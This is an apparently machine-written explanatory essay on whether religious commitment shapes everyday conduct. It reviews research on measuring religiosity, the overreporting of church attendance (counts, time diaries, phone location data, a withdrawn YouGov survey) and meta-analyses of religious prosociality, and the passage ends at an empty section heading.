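# Does religious commitment change everyday behavior?

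## What would it mean for religion to govern a life, and how could anyone tell?

Religious commitment is a person's attachment to a religion's teachings, its community, and practices such as worship, prayer and fasting. Most religious traditions teach that this commitment should shape a person's whole life, including work, money, food, sex and the treatment of strangers, and many believers say it does. Psychologists and sociologists have looked for this effect since at least the 1920s, and economists joined them later.

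Whether religious commitment changes everyday behavior is part of a wider question about whether the goals people profess affect what they do. Most life goals are too vague to check. Someone who wants to be a good friend, for example, can count almost any week as a success. Religious goals are often explicit, and they frequently come with rules precise enough for an outsider to see whether a person follows them. Observant Muslims do not eat or drink between dawn and sunset during Ramadan, observant Jews do not work on the Sabbath, and leaders of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints tell members to give a tenth of their income and to avoid alcohol, coffee and tea. Believers usually learn such rules as children and profess the faith behind them in public, often every week, so if professed goals affect behavior at all, they should do so in religion.

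Religion is also unusually broad. Unlike a diet or a career plan, which covers one part of life, a religion is a comprehensive goal system, a set of aims intended to govern all of life. James Fowler, who studied how faith develops, wrote that faith "is not a separate dimension of life, a compartmentalized specialty". This describes faith as its adherents understand it, and we need evidence to tell whether their conduct matches.

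### Religion as a top-level goal

In *Striving for the Sacred*, the psychologist Robert Emmons (2005) works out in some detail what it would mean for religion to rank highest among a person's goals. He starts from "personal strivings", the objectives that people are aware of and typically pursue in daily life. Researchers collect them by having people complete sentences about what they are trying to do. Answers have included "appear intelligent to others", "keep my beagles happy and healthy" and "do what is pleasing to God". Coders then sort the strivings into twelve categories. They mark a striving as spiritual if it concerns a higher power, ultimate purpose, or union with something larger than the self, such as humanity or nature, so a person with no religion can have spiritual strivings too.

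Emmons calls the highest of these goals "ultimate concerns", a phrase he also used in the title of his 1999 book, *The Psychology of Ultimate Concerns*. The phrase comes from the theologian Paul Tillich, who defined religion as the state of being gripped by a concern that "qualifies all other concerns as preliminary". Taken literally, this is a demanding definition, because a promotion or an appetite should give way when it conflicts with an ultimate concern.

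A goal at the top can also change the meaning of goals further down. In *Purposeful Action and the Striving for the Sacred* (2007), Emmons describes asking people to rate each of their strivings, from 1 to 5, on statements such as "God is present in this striving". Goals with no religious wording, such as staying independent despite a disability, can score high. Psychologists call it sanctification when a person comes to see an ordinary part of life as having spiritual significance. Emmons also has people judge, in a grid, whether each of their fifteen strivings helps, harms or has no effect on each of the others. If religion unifies a life, a believer's grid should contain few conflicts.

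*Religion, Self-Regulation, and Self-Control* (McCullough and Willoughby, 2009) explains how religion could affect actions, using a model by the psychologists Charles Carver and Michael Scheier that arranges goals on four levels. The top level is an idea of the person one would like to be. The next level is principles, such as "be forgiving". Principles lead to programs, such as keeping one's mind off hostile thoughts about a rude driver, and programs lead to small, nearly automatic actions, such as turning on the car radio. McCullough and Willoughby expect religion to act mostly on principles and programs. The person then compares their behavior with the standard and corrects any gap.

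Believers can correct their conduct in this way only if they have a clear standard, notice when they fall short of it, want to change enough to make the effort, and know a way to do so. If any of these is missing, even a sincere believer will go on behaving as before.

Emmons notes that strivings show what people are trying to do, "not necessarily what they are actually doing", and that someone can strive toward a goal for decades without reaching it. He quotes the apostle Paul, who told the church at Philippi that he had not yet attained his own goal and was pressing on. So lapses alone prove little, since a believer who loses his temper twice a week might have lost it every day without his religion. To measure religion's effect on him, researchers would need to know what he would have done without it, which nobody can observe. They have to compare different people, or the same people at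 different times, and most of the field's difficulties follow from this.

### Belief, belonging and practice

Researchers also need to define who counts as religious. Sociologists usually measure religiosity, or how religious a person is, through the "three Bs" of believing, belonging and behaving. Belief includes whether a person thinks God exists and takes an interest in human life. A typical survey question about belonging, given in Religion Unplugged's *Belief Vs. Behavior*, is "What's your present religion, if any?" Burge (2026) notes in *The Religious Behavior Index* that social scientists almost always measure behavior by attendance at services, because the question is simple and nearly every survey includes it. Some surveys add private prayer, scripture reading, prayer groups and online services. Many also ask people how important religion is to them.

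Religious belief, practice and affiliation can change separately within one life. Teresa, a hypothetical woman, grows up in a Catholic town. At seven she goes to Mass on Sundays and gives up sweets for Lent because her family does, though she could not explain the Trinity. At twenty-five she lives in a city, has not entered a church for years and says she has no religion, yet she believes that God exists and cares how she lives. At forty-five she no longer believes, but she writes "Catholic" on forms and goes to Mass most Sundays because her mother needs a lift and the choir is short of altos.

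A researcher who asked only about attendance would class Teresa as religious at seven and at forty-five, but one who asked only about belief in God would class her as religious only during her years in the city. Her story is not odd, because a person can believe, behave or belong without doing the other two, as Cesari (2020) points out in *belief*. Cesari adds that children acquire attachments and habits before they can put a belief into words. Some Muslims, for example, firmly say they belong to Islam while doubting its teachings, and distinguish "being Muslim" from being a "practicing Muslim" (Cesari, 2020).

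None of this shows whether Teresa pays her taxes. The word "behaving" can obscure the difference between religious practice and moral conduct, because scholars use it for both. In the sociologists' three Bs, it means religious practice, chiefly worship. *Believing, Bonding, Behaving, and Belonging*, by the psychologist Vassilis Saroglou (2011), uses it for following a religion's rules about right and wrong, and puts worship and prayer under "bonding", the emotional side of religion. It is safer to call worship and prayer "practice", and to treat honesty, generosity, drinking and other everyday behavior as conduct that religion may or may not affect. Otherwise a study could report that religion affects behavior when it has found only that religious people practice their religion, which is true by definition.

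Saroglou accepts that religiosity also works as a single trait, especially in a general population that includes people with no religion, because its parts tend to rise and fall together. One score is enough for many purposes, but it describes people like Teresa poorly and misses differences in motive. Emmons gives the example of two people, C.S. and J.I., who have identical scores for attendance, prayer and the importance of religion, although C.S. is trying to get closer to God and J.I. is trying to avoid punishment for his sins.

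The usual questions also fit some religions better than others. Questions about attendance presuppose congregations, those about belief in God presuppose monotheism, and those about affiliation presuppose organizations with members. *A Multilevel Approach to Religion* (2026) makes this criticism and concludes that such measures best suit Christianity in Western countries. A committed Buddhist or Hindu may therefore score low because the questions don't suit their religion.

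### What people say and what they do

Most research on religion and conduct relies on self-report, which is what people say they do in a survey or an interview. Researchers can also use observed behavior, which they count, record or test without depending on the person's word. *A comparison of self-report, systematic observation and third-party judgments of church attendance* covers three ways of measuring attendance in a Fijian village: asking villagers how often they go to church, writing down who comes, and asking villagers about each other.

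Researchers still use self-report because it is cheap, easy and less intrusive than following people around. Its best-known weakness is social desirability bias, the tendency to give the answer that makes one look good. The bias need not involve lying. The Fijian study distinguishes people who believe their own inaccurate answers from people who consciously manage the impression they make. *Measuring social desirability bias in a multi-ethnic cohort sample* stresses that what counts as a good answer varies with culture and with how sensitive the topic is. A familiar example of the bias is that people overstate how often they attend church.

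Inflated self-reports are a particular problem for the study of religion. Religious teaching praises generosity, so a person who wants to be a good Christian or a good Muslim has an extra reason to remember being generous. If the same person reports both their religion and their giving, the two can be correlated even when believers and nonbelievers give exactly the same amount.

A correlation, written *r*, measures how closely two things go together on a scale from -1 to 1, where zero means no linear link. Suppose a village has 100 religious and 100 nonreligious people, and half of the 200 give blood. If *r* is 0, 50 people in each group give blood. If *r* is 0.2, 60 of the religious villagers and 40 of the others do. If *r* is 1, every religious villager gives blood and nobody else does. A correlation of 0.2 would matter to a blood bank, but it would be a poor guide to what any one villager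 will do.

It also would not show that religion made the difference. The other main possibility is selection: certain kinds of people become or stay religious. McCullough and Willoughby raise this possibility in connection with self-control. A child who cannot sit still through a service may lose interest in religion, while a patient child may stay. Decades later, the congregation would consist of patient adults even if religion had not made anyone more patient. Age, sex, family and neighborhood can also make religion appear to change conduct, because each may influence both.

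Observation also has limits, because people may behave better when they know someone is watching, and researchers can't observe most drinking or sex. For these behaviors, the best available evidence is often indirect, such as medical tests, birth records or court files.

### Four tests

These difficulties suggest four tests for any claim that religion governs conduct.

1. The difference shows in observed behavior and not only in self-report. If it disappears when someone counts, it was a difference in how people describe themselves.
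2. It is not mere selection. Something has to indicate that the same people would have acted otherwise without their religion. Studies that follow people over years can help, as can experiments and outside events that change some people's religious practice almost by lottery.
3. It holds outside religious settings and when no one is watching. Anyone may behave well in a mosque or in front of the pastor. For a believer who thinks that God sees everything, an empty room should make no difference, so private conduct helps to separate the influence of God from that of the neighbors.
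4. It survives real cost. Where a religious rule and self-interest point the same way, obedience reveals nothing about which goal ranks higher. The two have to conflict, over money, pleasure, time or reputation.

Saroglou's account of religious morality makes the last test more precise. Much of what religions teach about right and wrong overlaps with the standards of the surrounding society, so a believer who keeps those rules may be acting no differently from the neighbors. But religions also set higher standards, such as self-sacrifice and strong control of impulses, and they contain taboos, which are absolute values that a person may not trade for anything else. A believer who holds a true taboo should keep it no matter what they have to give up.

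Few studies can apply all four tests. A laboratory experiment can record exactly how a person divides ten dollars with a stranger, but ten dollars is a small sacrifice. A vow of lifelong celibacy is a very large one, but the people who take it are a small, self-selected group with strong reasons to hide a lapse. An effect can also fail a test and still be real. If believers are more honest only when fellow believers can see them, their conduct really is different, though the congregation may govern it more than the goal does.

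### A governing goal or a local identity

Scholars bring two expectations to this evidence. The first is that religion is a governing goal. Believers hold their doctrines as they hold other beliefs about the world, and act on them. The philosopher Liam Ryan defends this view of belief in *Credo in unam credentiam* (2024), where he argues that religious beliefs differ from other beliefs in content but are otherwise of the standard kind. If religion governs in this way, believers should behave differently from nonbelievers in many parts of life, in private as well as in company, and the difference should grow with commitment.

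The other expectation is that religion is an identity that shapes what people do when something brings it to mind or when membership is at stake, and much less otherwise. The sociologist Mark Chaves laid the ground for this view in *Rain Dances in the Dry Season* (2010), an address to fellow scholars of religion. He argued that "religious congruence" is rare and that researchers too often presume it. By congruence he meant that a person's religious ideas fit together, that actions follow from them, and that the ideas stay active from one situation to the next (quoted in Wright 2011, *Religion incongruence as the norm*). Chaves uses the term "religious congruence fallacy" for explanations of behavior that assume this consistency without grounds.

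A review of Neil Van Leeuwen's book *Religion as Make-Believe* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains the contrast using maps. Some believers have one map of the world, which includes God's creation. Others have a second map that they use only in religious settings. Neither picture makes believers hypocrites, since a person can be wholly sincere about a map they use only some of the time.

Both expectations predict that religious people will pray more, attend worship, and dress differently where their religion has rules about dress, so these differences cannot decide between them. They differ on what a shopkeeper will do when alone with the till on a Tuesday. Worship should be the easy case for either expectation, and it is also where researchers have most often been able to check what people say against a count.

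## Do people attend worship as often as they say?

For decades, about 40% of Americans told Gallup pollsters that they had been to a church or synagogue in the past seven days. The sociologists Kirk Hadaway, Penny Long Marler and Mark Chaves trusted that figure until they compared it with church membership. If a steady share of a growing population was going to church, the churches should have been growing, but the combined membership of American denominations had hardly changed since the late 1960s (Hadaway and Marler, *Did You Really Go To Church This Week?*, 1998). So the three sociologists polled the residents of one county, counted attendance at its churches, and published the comparison in 1993.

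The researchers chose Ashtabula County, in rural Ohio. *New Survey Reveals Polling Bias* (1994), a summary of their study by the American advocacy group Freedom From Religion Foundation, describes how they drove every road in the county to find its churches. They found 172, 44 more than a national directory listed. They counted some congregations themselves and got average attendance for others from denominational yearbooks, phone calls and letters. In the poll, 35.8% of the county's Protestants claimed to attend, but the researchers' count put attendance at 19.6%.

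The researchers used attendance counts from 18 dioceses to estimate that about 28% of Catholics were at Mass in a given week, while 50% told pollsters they had been. In *More Evidence on U.S. Catholic Church Attendance*, Chaves and Cavendish (1994) extended the count to 48 dioceses, which included about 38% of American Catholics, and found that 26.7% attended. Hadaway and Marler later returned to Ashtabula, where the Catholic parishes kept no regular records, and attended 38 Masses in 13 parishes over several months. They estimated that 24% of the county's Catholics went in an average week, while 51% said in a county poll that they had.

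### The objections, and a check in one church

Andrew Greeley, a Catholic priest and sociologist, called the 1993 paper "a sloppy piece of work" and objected to judging all of Protestant America by one Ohio county. In a rebuttal quoted by Religion News Service (1998), he and the sociologist Michael Hout accepted that people exaggerate, but doubted that they report twice their true attendance. They looked at people who should feel little pressure to seem devout, such as well-educated skeptics and married people answering for their spouses. *A Review of Church Attendance Measures* (Smith, 1996) reports that they concluded from this that true attendance was about 91% of what people claimed. Smith also compares answers from the General Social Survey, a long-running national survey, in which 44.7% of married people said they had been to church in the past week and 42.8% said their spouse had.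 But people who think of their families as churchgoing may overstate a spouse's attendance as readily as their own.

Robert Woodberry, another sociologist, criticized both the count and the poll. He argued that the count made attendance look too low because it missed Catholics who went to Mass in hospital chapels, at shrines or on college campuses, and overestimated how many Catholics lived in the county. He also argued that polls make attendance look too high because they reach too many churchgoers, who are easier to find at home and more willing to answer questions. Woodberry put national attendance at about 29%. Hadaway rejected the point about the Catholic population and held to 21 or 22% at most.

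Critics also complained that the original study had not asked people about the specific dates when researchers counted attendance, so Marler and Hadaway designed a survey that did. In 1996 they posted observers around the sanctuary of a large white evangelical church in the Deep South and counted 984 people at worship on one Sunday. Then they interviewed 300 members. The Hartford Institute's *The Church Attendance Gap* reports that about 70% of those interviewed said they had attended worship, which would have meant 1,710 people in the building. When the interviewers asked whether they had been at worship or at some other church event, the share who said worship fell to 61%, which would still have meant 1,489 people.

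Sunday school allowed a better test because the church recorded attendance by name. *Testing the Attendance Gap in a Conservative Church* (Marler and Hadaway, 1999) compared each interviewed member's answer with the register. Of those interviewed, 60% said they had attended, but 38% were marked present. Most of the people who answered incorrectly were active members who said they came to church "every week". Members who normally came once a month or less correctly said they had missed the previous week.

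Woodberry's explanation, that polls reach too many churchgoers, cannot account for people who said they were in class but were not on the register. Still, this was one congregation, and polls elsewhere could have skewed samples. To look for such a skew around Boston, the survey researcher Philip Brenner sent interviewers to a sample of households that had not answered an earlier telephone survey, with an offer of 20 dollars (*Does Survey Nonresponse Bias Estimates of Religious Service Attendance?*, 2018). The original telephone respondents' answers implied that 39% of them attended in a given week, compared with 31% of those reached in the follow-up.

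Brenner treats the difference as minor because it could be due to chance and shrank to five points after he adjusted for age and other traits. But each group had fewer than 150 people, so the study could have missed a real effect. Even if the full difference is real, reaching too many churchgoers would have inflated the telephone estimate by less than a fifth, far too little to double it.

### Asking about Sunday without asking about church

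A time diary measures attendance without asking about it directly. An interviewer calls on a Monday and, without mentioning church, asks the person to describe what they did and where they were throughout Sunday, starting at midnight. A person who went to church will report it along with everything else. Someone who stayed home would have to invent a service and fit it into the morning, rather than just answer yes to a question.

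Diaries from the early 1990s put Sunday attendance at 27%, or nearly 30% after Smith added people who went only on other days. Ordinary survey questions in the same period gave 37 to 43%. The diaries came from a government-sponsored study of exposure to harmful substances, so the people filling them in had little reason to think about religion. Walsh (1998) reports in *Church, Lies, and Polling Data* that Stanley Presser and Linda Stinson, who analyzed the diaries, also went back to older ones and found that weekly attendance fell from 42% in 1965 to 26% in 1994. Gallup's figure stayed at about 40% throughout. People's claims therefore roughly matched their diaries in 1965, and the gap seems to have opened as attendance fell and the answers stayed the same.

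Hadaway and Marler found the same thing in San Francisco, where the Catholic archdiocese has counted Mass attendance since 1961. Over 35 years, attendance fell from 205,000 to 107,000. Yet surveys of the area in 1972 and 1996 found that the Catholic population and the share of Catholics who said they attended had both remained stable. Attendance can therefore fall steeply while polls show little change. The same caution applies to the Pew Research Center's October 2026 report, *Religion Remains Stable in the U.S.* Cooperman (2026) explains in *Methodology* that most of the report concerns what adults say about their attendance, their prayer, the importance of religion to them and their religious affiliation.

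People also report less attendance when the question is less direct. When Gallup gave Britons a list of things they might have done at the weekend, including going to church, watching television and taking a walk, about 14% chose church. When it used the American question in Britain, 21% said they had gone, and counts of British congregations suggest that only about 10% did. In the 1996 General Social Survey, interviewers asked about visits to the doctor, restaurants and movie theaters before asking about religious services. With this version, 30.6% said they had attended, compared with 37.1% with Gallup's wording. Smith cautions that the people who got the new version were already less frequent churchgoers, so the wording may explain only part of the drop.

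In *Exceptional behavior or exceptional identity?* (2011), Brenner examined whether Americans are unusual by comparing ordinary surveys with time diaries in several countries and treating the difference as overreporting. American surveys put attendance at 35 to 45% and American diaries at 24 to 25%, according to a press release quoted in Legally Sociable's *New study on American church attendance*. Canada had a similar gap, and the European countries had smaller ones. Measured by diary, American attendance looks much like that of several European countries.

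Hadaway and Marler disagree about Europe. In their British comparison, about twice as many people said they attended worship as were counted there, as in Ohio. The wording may explain part of this gap, since Hadaway and Marler used the direct American question, and Britons overstated their attendance much less when given the list.

Overreporting also occurs outside Christianity. *Overreporting Religion*, a blog post about a radio report, describes a study of prayer in Pakistan, Turkey and Palestine that compared people's claims with diaries and other evidence. People who considered religion important in their daily lives overstated how much they prayed, and the researcher said that such people in the United States overstate their church attendance.

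### Taking away the interviewer

If people exaggerate their attendance to impress an interviewer, they should do it less in an online survey. In 2013 the Public Religion Research Institute (PRRI) put the same questions to two random samples of Americans, 2,002 by telephone and 2,317 online. PRRI's *Catholics and white mainline Protestants most likely religious groups to exaggerate* reports that 36% of the telephone sample said they attended weekly, compared with 31% of the online sample. The difference was larger for the share who said they seldom or never attended, which was 30% by telephone and 43% online.

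The gap between telephone and online answers differed a good deal from group to group. Among Catholics, 15% said by telephone that they seldom or never attended, compared with 33% online. The gap was smaller among white evangelicals, at 9% and 17%. Black Protestants showed one of the larger differences in weekly attendance, with 54% claiming it by telephone and 40% online (Christianity Today, 2014). Even among people with no religion, 73% said by telephone that they seldom or never attended, compared with 91% online.

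These surveys used two different samples, so some of the difference may come from who took part. Still, people appear to report more attendance to a live interviewer. This effect is too small to explain the whole gap between reported and actual attendance, because the 31% who reported weekly attendance online is still well above what counts and diaries would support. In Boston, Brenner found no sign of the effect. People who answered an automated telephone survey reported about as much attendance as those who spoke to an interviewer at their door.

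The studies so far mostly compare totals, so they don't show whether the people who report attending most often actually do. If everyone exaggerated by half, the most frequent churchgoers would still report the highest attendance. In the Fijian village study, researchers tested this by recording who came to 48 services over more than eight months and comparing the record with what each villager had said. Stated attendance did not reliably predict observed attendance. Women with two or more children were more likely to overstate their attendance than women with fewer. Villagers' judgments of one another predicted observed attendance better than their reports about themselves, and, surprisingly, so did their answers about how religious they were.

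A village where everyone knows everyone is a special case. *Investigating the Effect of Bias in Survey Measures of Church Attendance* (2012) compared surveys and diaries from 14 countries over four decades. Demographic traits were related to attendance in much the same way in both. Surveys can therefore show roughly which groups attend more, even when they are wrong about how many people attend.

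### Two million phones

Diaries cover a single day, so they can't measure how often one person goes to church over a year, but phone location data can. *Religious Worship Attendance in America* (Pope, 2024) used data from 2.1 million American smartphones between April 2019 and February 2020, just before the pandemic. Apps on the phones reported their locations, typically every five minutes or less, and the data supplier inferred visits to particular buildings from clusters of these locations. Pope kept only phones that recorded a visit somewhere on at least 325 of the 335 days.

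Pope counted a visit as worship if it took place on the religion's main day, which is Sunday for most Christians, Friday for Muslims, and Friday evening or Saturday for Jews. This excludes visits for weekday preschool and choir practice. He called people weekly attenders if they went in at least 36 of the 47 weeks, which lets them miss about one week a month for illness or travel. By that standard, 5% of Americans attended weekly. In the Pew survey he used for comparison, 22% said they did.

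The gap narrows and then reverses for less frequent attendance. Pope found that 21% went at least monthly (11 of the 47 weeks), while 30% claimed to. But 73% entered a place of worship on its main day at least once during the year, while only 46% reported attending at least once a year. People probably didn't underreport their attendance. Pew asked them in its survey to exclude weddings and funerals, whereas phone data don't show why someone is in a church.

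Churches are fuller than the 5% might suggest, because many people attend fairly often but not every week. Pope estimates that about 45 million people, or 14% of the population, attend worship in a typical week, with nearly 50% more at Easter and Christmas. Time diaries give somewhat higher figures. In the American Time Use Survey, a large government survey that asks people how they spent the previous day, 19% had attended worship on a typical Sunday in 2019. Lohr (2025), in *How Many People Attend Religious Services?*, used the 2022 survey to put attendance in a typical week between 14.0% and 19.6%. The lower figure counts only Sunday, and the upper one adds up all seven days, so it counts some people more than once.

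Pope checked his method against crowds of known size. It predicted average attendance at baseball games almost exactly (30,364 against an actual 30,313) but undercounted basketball crowds by about 30%. The location data covered only 228,000 of the country's roughly 380,000 places of worship, so he scaled up the results to account for the missing ones. Congregations that meet in schools, parks or rented rooms are largely absent from the data.

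Phone data also omit visits by people who leave their phones at home. In a separate survey of almost 5,000 people, 87% of those who attended services said they always or almost always took their phones with them. Pope concludes that the bias is small, except for groups such as Orthodox Jews, who do not use phones on the Sabbath. The bias could matter more for the weekly figure than for the others, because the cutoff is strict. Someone who went to church in 44 of the 47 weeks, but whose phone recorded only four out of five visits, would show about 35 visits, one short of the cutoff for weekly attendance.

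The choice of day also affects the estimate. Pope's main definition leaves out Saturday evening Masses, for example, which Catholics can attend instead of Sunday Mass. When he counted a visit on any day of the week, the share of weekly attenders rose to 9%. He considers this an upper bound, since it must include parents taking children to a church preschool. But counting every day doesn't correct for worshippers who forget their phones or for buildings missing from the data, so the true figure could be higher. Those errors would have to be very large to account for the gap between 9% and 22%.

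Religious groups differed widely. About one in seven people whom Pope classed as Latter-day Saints attended weekly, three times the national rate. In Religion News Service's *How many Mormons are actually in church every week in the US?*, Pope, an active member of that church, says its members overclaim like everyone else. The church has about a third as many weekly attenders as surveys suggest. Protestants overclaimed by a factor of four, and Catholics by more. Surveys suggest that the United States has five times as many Catholics as Latter-day Saints attending weekly, but in the phone data, slightly more Latter-day Saints than Catholics did so.

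Pope could also use the phone location data to check whether frequent worshippers avoid places that many religions disapprove of. The table shows the share of each group that visited each kind of place at least once in the period. The monthly group includes the weekly attenders, and the yearly group includes both.

| Place visited | No worship visits | At least yearly | At least monthly | Weekly |
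|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strip club | 2% | 2% | 1.4% | 0.9% |
| Casino | 37% | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Liquor store | 46% | 47% | 42% | 39% |
| Tobacco store | 60% | 63% | 62% | 61% |

These findings come from observed behavior, most of it away from the congregation. Weekly attenders were less than half as likely as people who never attended to visit a strip club, and they went to casinos and liquor stores less often. Occasional worshippers were as likely to visit these places as people who never attended, or slightly more likely. Frequent worship made no real difference to tobacco store visits. 39% of weekly attenders went to a liquor store, though many religions permit moderate drinking and not everyone who enters one buys alcohol.

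Pope does not claim that worship keeps people out of casinos. The data did not include age or sex, and a congregation with many older women would make few visits to strip clubs even if worship had no effect on behavior. Weekly attenders also went to the gym less often than people who never attended (29 times compared with 34), a difference that religion seems unlikely to have caused. The pattern is as consistent with selection as it is with religion acting as a governing goal.

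### The British revival that YouGov withdrew

In April 2025 the Bible Society, a British charity, published *The Quiet Revival*, a report based on a survey by the polling company YouGov. It claimed that the share of people in England and Wales who went to church at least once a month rose from 8% in 2018 to 12% in 2024, and from 4% to 16% among 18- to 24-year-olds. The report received wide press coverage, but researchers on religion began to question it almost at once because other surveys found no such rise.

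In March 2026 YouGov told the Bible Society that it had not properly switched on some of its quality controls, and the society withdrew the report. According to Research Live's *YouGov church attendance report withdrawn due to fraudulent responses*, YouGov had found fraudulent respondents in the 2024 sample, especially in the groups the survey had concentrated on, and there were enough of them to shift the main result by a few points. YouGov had set quotas for combinations of age and ethnicity, and where genuine respondents are scarce, a few fake ones have a large effect on the results.

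These respondents had little in common with the church members who wrongly said they had been at Sunday school. Anyone can sign up to YouGov and earn points or rewards for completing surveys. Religion News Service's *UK's Bible Society on the defensive after retracting report on revival* quotes Chris Curtis, who has worked for polling companies, as saying that one person may run many fake or semi-automated accounts to collect the payments. Such answers are not evidence of anyone's religion. Pollsters can deal with them by checking identities or sampling at random, but sincere churchgoers in a random sample will still overstate their attendance.

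The annual British Social Attitudes survey picks addresses at random, so people can't volunteer for it. NatCen's *No revival in sight* reports that 5% of adults in 2025 said they attended a Christian service weekly, compared with 8% in 2018. Among people under 35, the figure was 4%. If some congregations look younger, the most likely reason is that they have lost older people. Weekly attendance among those aged 70 and over fell from 18% in 2017 to 9%.

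These figures are also self-reports, so actual attendance may be lower. The survey moved from face-to-face interviews to online questionnaires in 2020. If people report less churchgoing online than to an interviewer, as PRRI's results suggest, the change of method could explain part of the fall since 2018. The figures since the change are more comparable with each other, and they show no revival: 12% of Christians said they attended weekly in 2021, during the pandemic, and 13% said so in 2025.

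The Bible Society still says its general conclusion was right, citing rising Bible sales and more sign-ups for a popular introductory course on Christianity. Both increases could be real even if no more people are going to church regularly. YouGov agreed to repeat the survey in 2026 with tighter controls and planned to finish the interviews by early summer.

### Why sincere people overstate

The evidence suggests that most people who wrongly say they were in church do not think they are lying, though some must be. Hadaway and Marler describe an active church member, a longtime employee of the National Council of Churches, who said that if Gallup called after a Sunday she had missed, she would still say she had gone. She did not think this would be a lie. She supported the church and usually attended, so in her view a "no" would have given the wrong impression.

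Some people count activities other than worship services when asked whether they attended. One man in Ashtabula County had counted mowing the church lawn, but such cases made up less than 2% of the people polled. In the 1996 General Social Survey, follow-up questions about what people had attended lowered the attendance estimate from 30.6% to about 28%.

Memory errors explain some of the overreporting. People often remember an event as more recent than it was, which survey researchers call telescoping, so they may count a service two weeks ago as within "the last seven days". But telescoping should also affect people who go once a month and last went ten days ago, and in the Southern church those people answered accurately. Forgetting explains even less, because it should lead some people to leave out a service they had attended. Smith reports that a check for such cases in the General Social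 Survey found none.

Brenner's explanation is that when an interviewer asks what happened last week, the respondent takes the question to be whether he is a churchgoing person, and he is, so he says yes. Hadaway and Marler give much the same explanation, using the example of a woman they call Carol, who went to church almost every week as a girl and now goes with her family mainly at Christmas and Easter. She donates her silk-screening to youth retreats, still goes to church alone when she can, and likes to think of herself as a regular member. If a pollster called, she might well say she had gone last Sunday.

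The idea that people answer according to their religious identity explains several findings that the alternatives do not. The people who overstate most are those who say they attend every week, and answering "no" would conflict most with how they see themselves. Diaries, which don't ask about identity, produce lower figures. The gap widened as attendance fell, as it would if people stopped attending before they stopped thinking of themselves as churchgoers. In *Pray tell* (2010), a University of Michigan press release, Brenner suggests that Americans may stand out for how religious they consider themselves rather than for what they do.

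Two findings don't fit the idea that people overstate their attendance because they see themselves as churchgoers. In 1995 the National Election Studies, an American academic survey, tried telling people that many regular churchgoers miss a weekend, asking them to think about the weather and the hymns, and letting them answer "I usually go, but didn't this weekend". Regular churchgoers who had stayed home could have chosen that answer and still identified as churchgoers, so the share claiming to have attended should have fallen. Yet 31.9% said they had attended, almost the same as the 32.3% who said so when asked in the usual way. A churchgoing identity also doesn't explain why people with no religion claimed more attendance on the telephone than online. A wish to look good to the interviewer is a better explanation.

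Regular churchgoers probably overstate their attendance mainly because they see themselves as churchgoing people, and partly because they misremember or want to be polite. If so, their religious goal is sincere, but it shapes how they describe themselves more reliably than how they spend Sunday morning. They go to church more often than other people, but less often than they think they should.

Studies of generosity or drinking that sort people by self-reported attendance count some people who often miss services as frequent attenders. These people may also overstate how much they help others.

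## Are religious people more generous and honest when their behavior is observed?

In surveys, religious people report giving more to charity, volunteering more and helping others more often than nonreligious people do. Kelly (2022), in *God Salience Increases Christians' Generosity to Both Ingroup and Outgroup Members*, cites more than a dozen studies with such results. *The Influence of Divine Rewards and Punishments on Religious Prosociality* describes a study of more than 70 countries in which people who were more religious were also more likely to belong to charitable organizations. Psychologists call behavior that benefits others prosocial, and they call the claim that religion increases it religious prosociality.

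In *Religion and Cooperation across the Globe*, the economists Valencia Caicedo, Dohmen and Pondorfer (2023) compared members of five world religions with nonreligious people in the same country, using survey answers from about 75,500 people in 71 countries. After adjusting for age, sex, education, income and math skill, they found that the religious people scored higher on altruism, trust and readiness to return a favor. The difference was about twice as large as the one between men and women, and smaller in countries with stronger state institutions. The survey questions are better than most because researchers had checked them against people's choices in experiments, but people can still give answers that flatter themselves.

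Surveys of charitable giving also don't show what the money pays for. Religious people give mostly to religious organizations, as Patheos' *Does religious belief make you a better person?* notes in a summary of work by the psychologist Luke Galen. A donation to a congregation may fund a food bank or an organist's salary, and survey respondents will probably count both as charity.

### Reports against behavior

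In *Religiosity predicts prosociality, especially when measured by self-report* (2024), Kelly, Kramer and Shariff pooled the results of almost 60 years of studies in a meta-analysis. They collected 701 measurements of the link between religiosity and helpful or harmful behavior, with harmful behavior counted in reverse. These came from 237 samples with a total of 811,663 participants. The overall correlation was 0.13. It was 0.15 for behavior that people reported themselves and 0.06 for behavior that researchers measured directly.

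Both correlations are small. Suppose researchers split a group of people into a more religious half and a less religious half, then split the same group into a more generous half and a less generous half. If the two splits correlate at 0.15, about 57.5% of the more religious people are in the more generous half, compared with 42.5% of the less religious. At 0.06, the figures are 53% and 47%, so someone who used religiosity to guess which people were generous would be right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

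*A meta-analysis of religious prosociality*, an earlier version of the work with 179 effects, also put the figure for self-reports at 0.15. Its figure for measured behavior was 0.04, which was only marginally significant. The larger analysis makes a real difference in behavior more likely, but that difference is still less than half the size of the one in self-reports. All these figures are averages of studies whose results vary a good deal.

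Kelly and colleagues discuss three explanations for the gap. Laboratory tasks may miss some of the good that religious people do. Religious people may exaggerate how much they help. Or people who want to look good may overstate both their religion and their kindness.

Better data could separate these explanations. If laboratory tasks are the problem, religiosity should predict help that requires sacrifice in ordinary life more strongly than it predicts choices in a game. A researcher could test this with a blood bank's list of donors or a hospice's log of volunteer hours. The researcher could also compare these records with what people claim, as Marler and Hadaway did with the Sunday school register, to see whether religious people exaggerate more than others. Testing whether one wish inflates people's answers about both religion and generosity requires a measure of religiosity that doesn't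 depend on their word, such as recorded attendance. If one wish does inflate both, recorded attendance should predict claimed generosity much less well than claimed attendance does.

Xygalatas and Lang's *Prosociality and Religion* describes experiments by Will Gervais and Ara Norenzayan (2012) in which highly religious people gave more of the answers that make a person look good. The questionnaire included statements that were too good to be true, such as always being a good listener, no matter who is talking. Saroglou's *Religion, Spirituality, and Altruism* (2013) reports that when researchers adjust for this tendency, the link between religion and self-reported helpfulness shrinks but doesn't disappear. Exaggeration therefore seems to explain some of the link, though the adjustment depends on how well the questionnaire measures exaggeration.

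Religious people say that they value forgiveness and practice it, but in the experiments that Saroglou reviews, the more religious participants retaliated as much as the others. Participants could choose hard questions for someone who had given them a bad evaluation, withhold money from someone disruptive, or give electric shocks to a fictitious opponent who provoked them. Religious people may forgive relatives and colleagues more readily than an annoying stranger in a laboratory. Yet Kelly points out that people who give more in economic games also tend to be more generous outside them, so researchers can't dismiss laboratory results as irrelevant to ordinary life.

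### Helping on the street and during the day

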